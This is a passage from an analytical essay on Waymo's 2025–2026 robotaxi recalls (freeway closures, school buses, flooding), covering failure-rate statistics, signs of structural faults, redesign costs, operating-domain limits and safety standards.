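Suppose a fleet has 13 failures in two months, or 6.5 a month, and the company installs a fix. The table assumes that traffic stays the same after the fix, which it rarely does.

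| Time without a failure | Upper bound on the new rate | Reduction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 6.5 a month | Hardly any |
| One month | 3 a month | About twofold |
| Two months | 1.5 a month | About fourfold |
| Four and a half months | 0.65 a month | Tenfold |

Two weeks without a failure therefore show only that the rate has probably fallen, not by how much. The table also assumes the old rate is known exactly. Allowing for chance in the original 13 failures raises the time needed to show a tenfold fall to just over five months. A single failure during the wait raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the company would need more than seven months in total.

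The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but Waymo's were not. The 13 incursions of April and May happened on only three dates, because several cars made the same mistake on the same day. If the company counts days with incursions instead of cars, it has three in two months. It then needs two months without an incursion to show any fall in the rate, and 20 to show a tenfold fall.

Waymo's recall accounts list no incursion between 25 June and 1 October, a little over three months. Counting by cars, from a starting rate of 6.5 a month, would have shown about a sevenfold improvement, whereas counting by days would have shown that the rate had fallen by at least a third or so. The count by days was a much better guide to what happened next.

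Months are a poor measure of exposure, so Waymo could instead count the closed lanes its cars encounter. 3,000 independent encounters without an incursion would put the failure rate below one in 1,000. Waymo can also replay recorded closures in simulation, which is faster and safer but tests only the kinds of closure it has already recorded.

### One cause or several

Failures with the same outcome can have different causes, as Waymo's school-bus recall shows. Drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then moved off too early. Waymo traced this to two parts of its software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An older feature kept cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software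 predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a stopped car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a patch that gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way. It knew of 12 police citations for the behaviour, the last on 14 November. According to The Robot Report, Austin's school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have received the patch yet.

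That can't explain why a car passed a bus loading pupils in Austin on 12 January 2026, an incident described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had stopped behind the bus, then drove on after a remote agent gave it a mistaken answer. The patch to the software's priorities could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this. Head Topics' news summary, *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, probably describes the same incident.

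In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the patch was adequate, because "a majority of incidents" came after it (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

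The flooding recall adds another kind of failure, in which the system detects a hazard but responds too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but didn't stop, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

At least two common causes could plausibly explain these failures. The software may give serious hazards too little weight when it chooses what to do. It put getting out of a bus's way above staying stopped, and it only slowed down for deep water. In the June freeway recall, Waymo reported that cars had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Hogan offers another explanation in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, arguing that driving is partly social and that robotaxis struggle when people improvise the rules, for example by waving cars through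 or weaving a patrol car across the lanes. This fits the traffic break and the police hand signals well, but not the flood.

Both explanations were easy to form after the fact, but a real common cause should also predict which failures come next. For example, if the weighting is at fault, cars should enter closed lanes mostly when they are also avoiding something else, and rarely on an empty road. Waymo could check this in its recordings.

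Even a shared cause may not be structural. Almost any fault can sound structural if it is described broadly enough. For example, a car's failure to detect an orange cone could be described as the lack of an architecture for temporary road layouts. A narrower criterion is whether a correction inside one part could remove the hazard. In the Therac-25, that would have required engineers to find every dangerous bug, including those no one had seen yet. In Waymo's cars, retraining the detector might correct errors with thousands of kinds of road closure at once without changing how the system's parts depend on each other, so it would be a patch however much behaviour it changed. Hogan expects Waymo to solve these problems one at a time, "recall by recall", which is also how a sound design would improve in an unpredictable world.

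Public evidence doesn't settle whether the cause of the freeway incursions is structural. In the June filing, Waymo left the cause field empty and described the defect as the cars giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The two explanations would need different remedies. To settle the question, Waymo would have to disclose whether the software had detected the closure in each of the 24 incursions and, if so, what outweighed it. It could also run the June software on the May scenes and the 6 November software on those from 9 November. If the same software handled every old scene but failed on new ones in a different way each time, the case for a structural change would be much stronger.

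### What a redesign can cost

The fourth premise is often the hardest to defend, because a redesign brings new faults and discards operating experience. In the school-bus recall, for example, the feature for staying out of the way of priority vehicles had caused no known problem of this kind until Waymo changed the prediction method. If one new method can make an old feature hazardous, replacing many parts at once could create several such hazards.

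Lost experience also takes a long time to rebuild. Suppose the old design causes one dangerous event every 10 million miles. By the formula above, the new design must drive 30 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. A fleet that drives four million miles a week could do that in less than eight weeks, but only by putting the untested design in every car. If the company put it in only 5 percent of the cars, it would need almost three years.

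The comparison can be put into a formula. Let *r*₀ be the number of harmful events per month if the company keeps patching, and *r*₁ the number with the new design. Let *D* be the months it takes to build the new design, *T* the months the service will run from now, and *J* the extra events caused by the new design's own early faults. The redesign reduces total harm if

(*r*₀ − *r*₁)(*T* − *D*) > *J*.

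Suppose the patched design causes two events a month. The new design would take a year to build, cause ten extra events through early faults, and otherwise cause 0.2 events a month. The redesign then reduces total harm if the service runs for more than about 18 months from the start of the work. If continued patching would bring the old design down to 0.5 events a month, the service would have to run for almost four years for the redesign to reduce harm. The result therefore depends heavily on how well future patches will work, and a company whose last two patches failed should lower its estimate of that.

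A redesign can, however, keep most of the existing system. AECL kept the Therac-25 and added a hardware shutoff, and Boeing kept MCAS and made it compare two sensors. After this kind of change, most of the operating experience with the main system still applies. Such a change is usually the better choice when the structural fault is a missing protection.

On freeways, the equivalent might be a separate program that uses road agencies' closure lists and its own simple cone detector, and can only forbid a lane. It would give false alarms, perhaps at cones that a road crew had left on the shoulder. At 65 miles per hour a car covers 29 metres every second, so it can't simply stop when there is an alarm. Slowing down and moving to an open lane would be safer, but the main system would have to find that lane, and it may be the part that has failed.

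### Five signs of a structural fault

Since nobody can observe "structure" directly, engineers have to infer it from how a system fails. Five signs make a redesign more likely to be necessary:

- **Failures recur under a new trigger.** The patch closed one path to the hazard, and the system found its way there by another.
- **Peak demand exceeds fallback capacity.** When requests for help arrive faster than people can answer, better answers don't solve the problem. A retry loop that keeps a service overloaded, as in a metastable failure, can have the same effect.
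- **A protection depends on what it protects.** The same error can then cause the danger and hide it.
- **A premise of the safety proof is false.** The engineers have to repeat the argument, and may find that it can't be repaired without a new part.
- **Exceptions multiply.** Each special rule can conflict with the others. Five rules form 10 pairs that engineers need to check, and 20 rules form 190.

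The next table applies these signs to the four cases.

| Sign | Therac-25 | Freeway closures | School buses | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trigger | Yes: fast editing, then a counter | Yes in May: cones after ramp signs. Unknown in autumn | Yes: the software's priorities, then an agent's answer | Possibly: more cars entered floodwater later |
| Demand above capacity | Doesn't apply | No evidence | No evidence | Possible, since a storm affects many cars |
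| Dependent protection | Yes: one program set up and checked the beam | Partly: the car slows if it detects the zone | Partly: the agent relies on the car's cameras | Less so: weather data and maps limit where cars go |
| False premise | Yes: the manufacturer's analysis made dangerous software errors seem almost impossible | Unknown without Waymo's safety argument | Yes: that a car stopped for a bus would stay stopped | Yes: that slowing down would be enough |
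| More exceptions | Yes, even for a key on the keyboard | Some | Some | Some: excluded roads and weather |

The Therac-25 shows every sign that can apply to it. In the freeway case, the strongest sign is that one protection depends on the car's own detection. Part of the June remedy slows a car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which can't help a car that hasn't detected one. But Waymo also gave its cars better information about planned closures, which doesn't depend on their cameras, and arranged for more remote assistance if a car enters a zone anyway. So the protection may be fairly independent for planned closures, but it may not be for cones that a crew puts out without notice.

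Exceptions are harder to judge from outside. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions earlier Waymo recalls over poles and towed vehicles, in addition to those over floods and school buses. A long list of recalls could mean that special rules are piling up in the software, or that the company reports its faults promptly because it can correct them remotely in cars it owns. The number of rules would be better evidence, but Waymo hasn't published it.

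In the school-bus case, at least two of the signs that a design must change were clearly present, yet patching may have worked in the end, which is a reason not to decide by counting the signs. Waymo's cars received 12 citations in about seven weeks in 2025, or roughly seven a month. They received none between the end of March and early November 2026, which includes about five months of school. With equal traffic, that would show a fall of more than tenfold, and Waymo's total mileage has grown. But citations can miss violations, because a police officer or a camera has to record each one and someone has to follow it up. In its inquiry, NHTSA can compare the citations with the cars' own recordings.

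### A narrower operating domain in the meantime

People need protection while a company patches or redesigns its system. The quickest way to provide it is usually to narrow the operating domain, because engineers can do this before they know why the system failed. A car that is kept off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, whether the fault is in its detector or its priorities.

Narrowing the domain hurts Waymo, but only to a limited extent. Potter reports that only five of its 15 metropolitan areas had freeway service, and the company still provides over half a million trips a week on other streets. Those trips take longer, however, and expose passengers and pedestrians to more junctions, so some of the risk removed from freeways shifts to those streets.

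A restriction works best when its boundary is easy to recognise. A map shows where the freeways are, but floods are harder to locate because they move. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. This covered only some of the places where water could be dangerous. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and in November several cars stopped in floodwater in San Francisco.

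School buses run on a predictable timetable, so Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Stopping at those times would have lost Waymo a few hours of business a day, but it would have protected pupils from failures whose causes no one had identified yet, including a remote agent's mistake.

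Narrowing the domain to exclude freeways also means that Waymo's driverless cars meet no freeway closures, so they produce no evidence about whether the fix works. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which provides some of that evidence. But a specialist who takes over early prevents the incursion that the test should count, so engineers have to simulate what the car would have done. A small test fleet also meets far fewer closures than thousands of robotaxis would.

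An interim measure can easily stay in place indefinitely if nobody sets a date for the permanent fix. In a letter acknowledging the flooding recall, NHTSA told Waymo that the company hadn't yet supplied a remedy and had to file an amended report describing one.

### What the standards and California require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of two industry standards that cover what should happen after a fix fails. It deals with hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as a detector missing a certain arrangement of cones. Engineers have to identify the conditions that trigger the hazard, then improve the function or restrict its use, and test again. They also have to monitor the system in service and reassess the risk when they learn of a new hazard. If a fix fails, they therefore repeat the process, using the failure as new evidence.

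UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Philip Koopman helped write, builds on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. A company following the standard has to choose measurements that would reveal if a claim in the argument were false. For example, it might claim that its vehicles enter fewer than one in 10,000 of the closed lanes they encounter, and count the times they do. If the count is too high, the company has to correct the latest software error and also find out why its argument had led it to expect fewer.

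Neither standard limits how many fixes can fail before a company must redesign its product. That is reasonable, because two failures with separate causes may need two patches, while one failure can reveal a missing interlock. But without a limit, the company that would have to pay for the redesign decides whether to do it.

California's rules give a regulator more influence over that decision. Freedom Bunker reports that on 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that let it restrict particular operations of a driverless fleet and let police cite the company for its cars' traffic violations. The freeway order has no end date. According to CBS News, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, and the DMV will then decide whether they may return.

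The DMV hasn't published how much evidence it wants. Relying on a few incident-free weeks of testing would repeat the summer's mistake. It would be better to ask how many separate closures, including unannounced ones, the cars have passed without a specialist having to keep them out, and to ask for an explanation of each of the 24 incursions.
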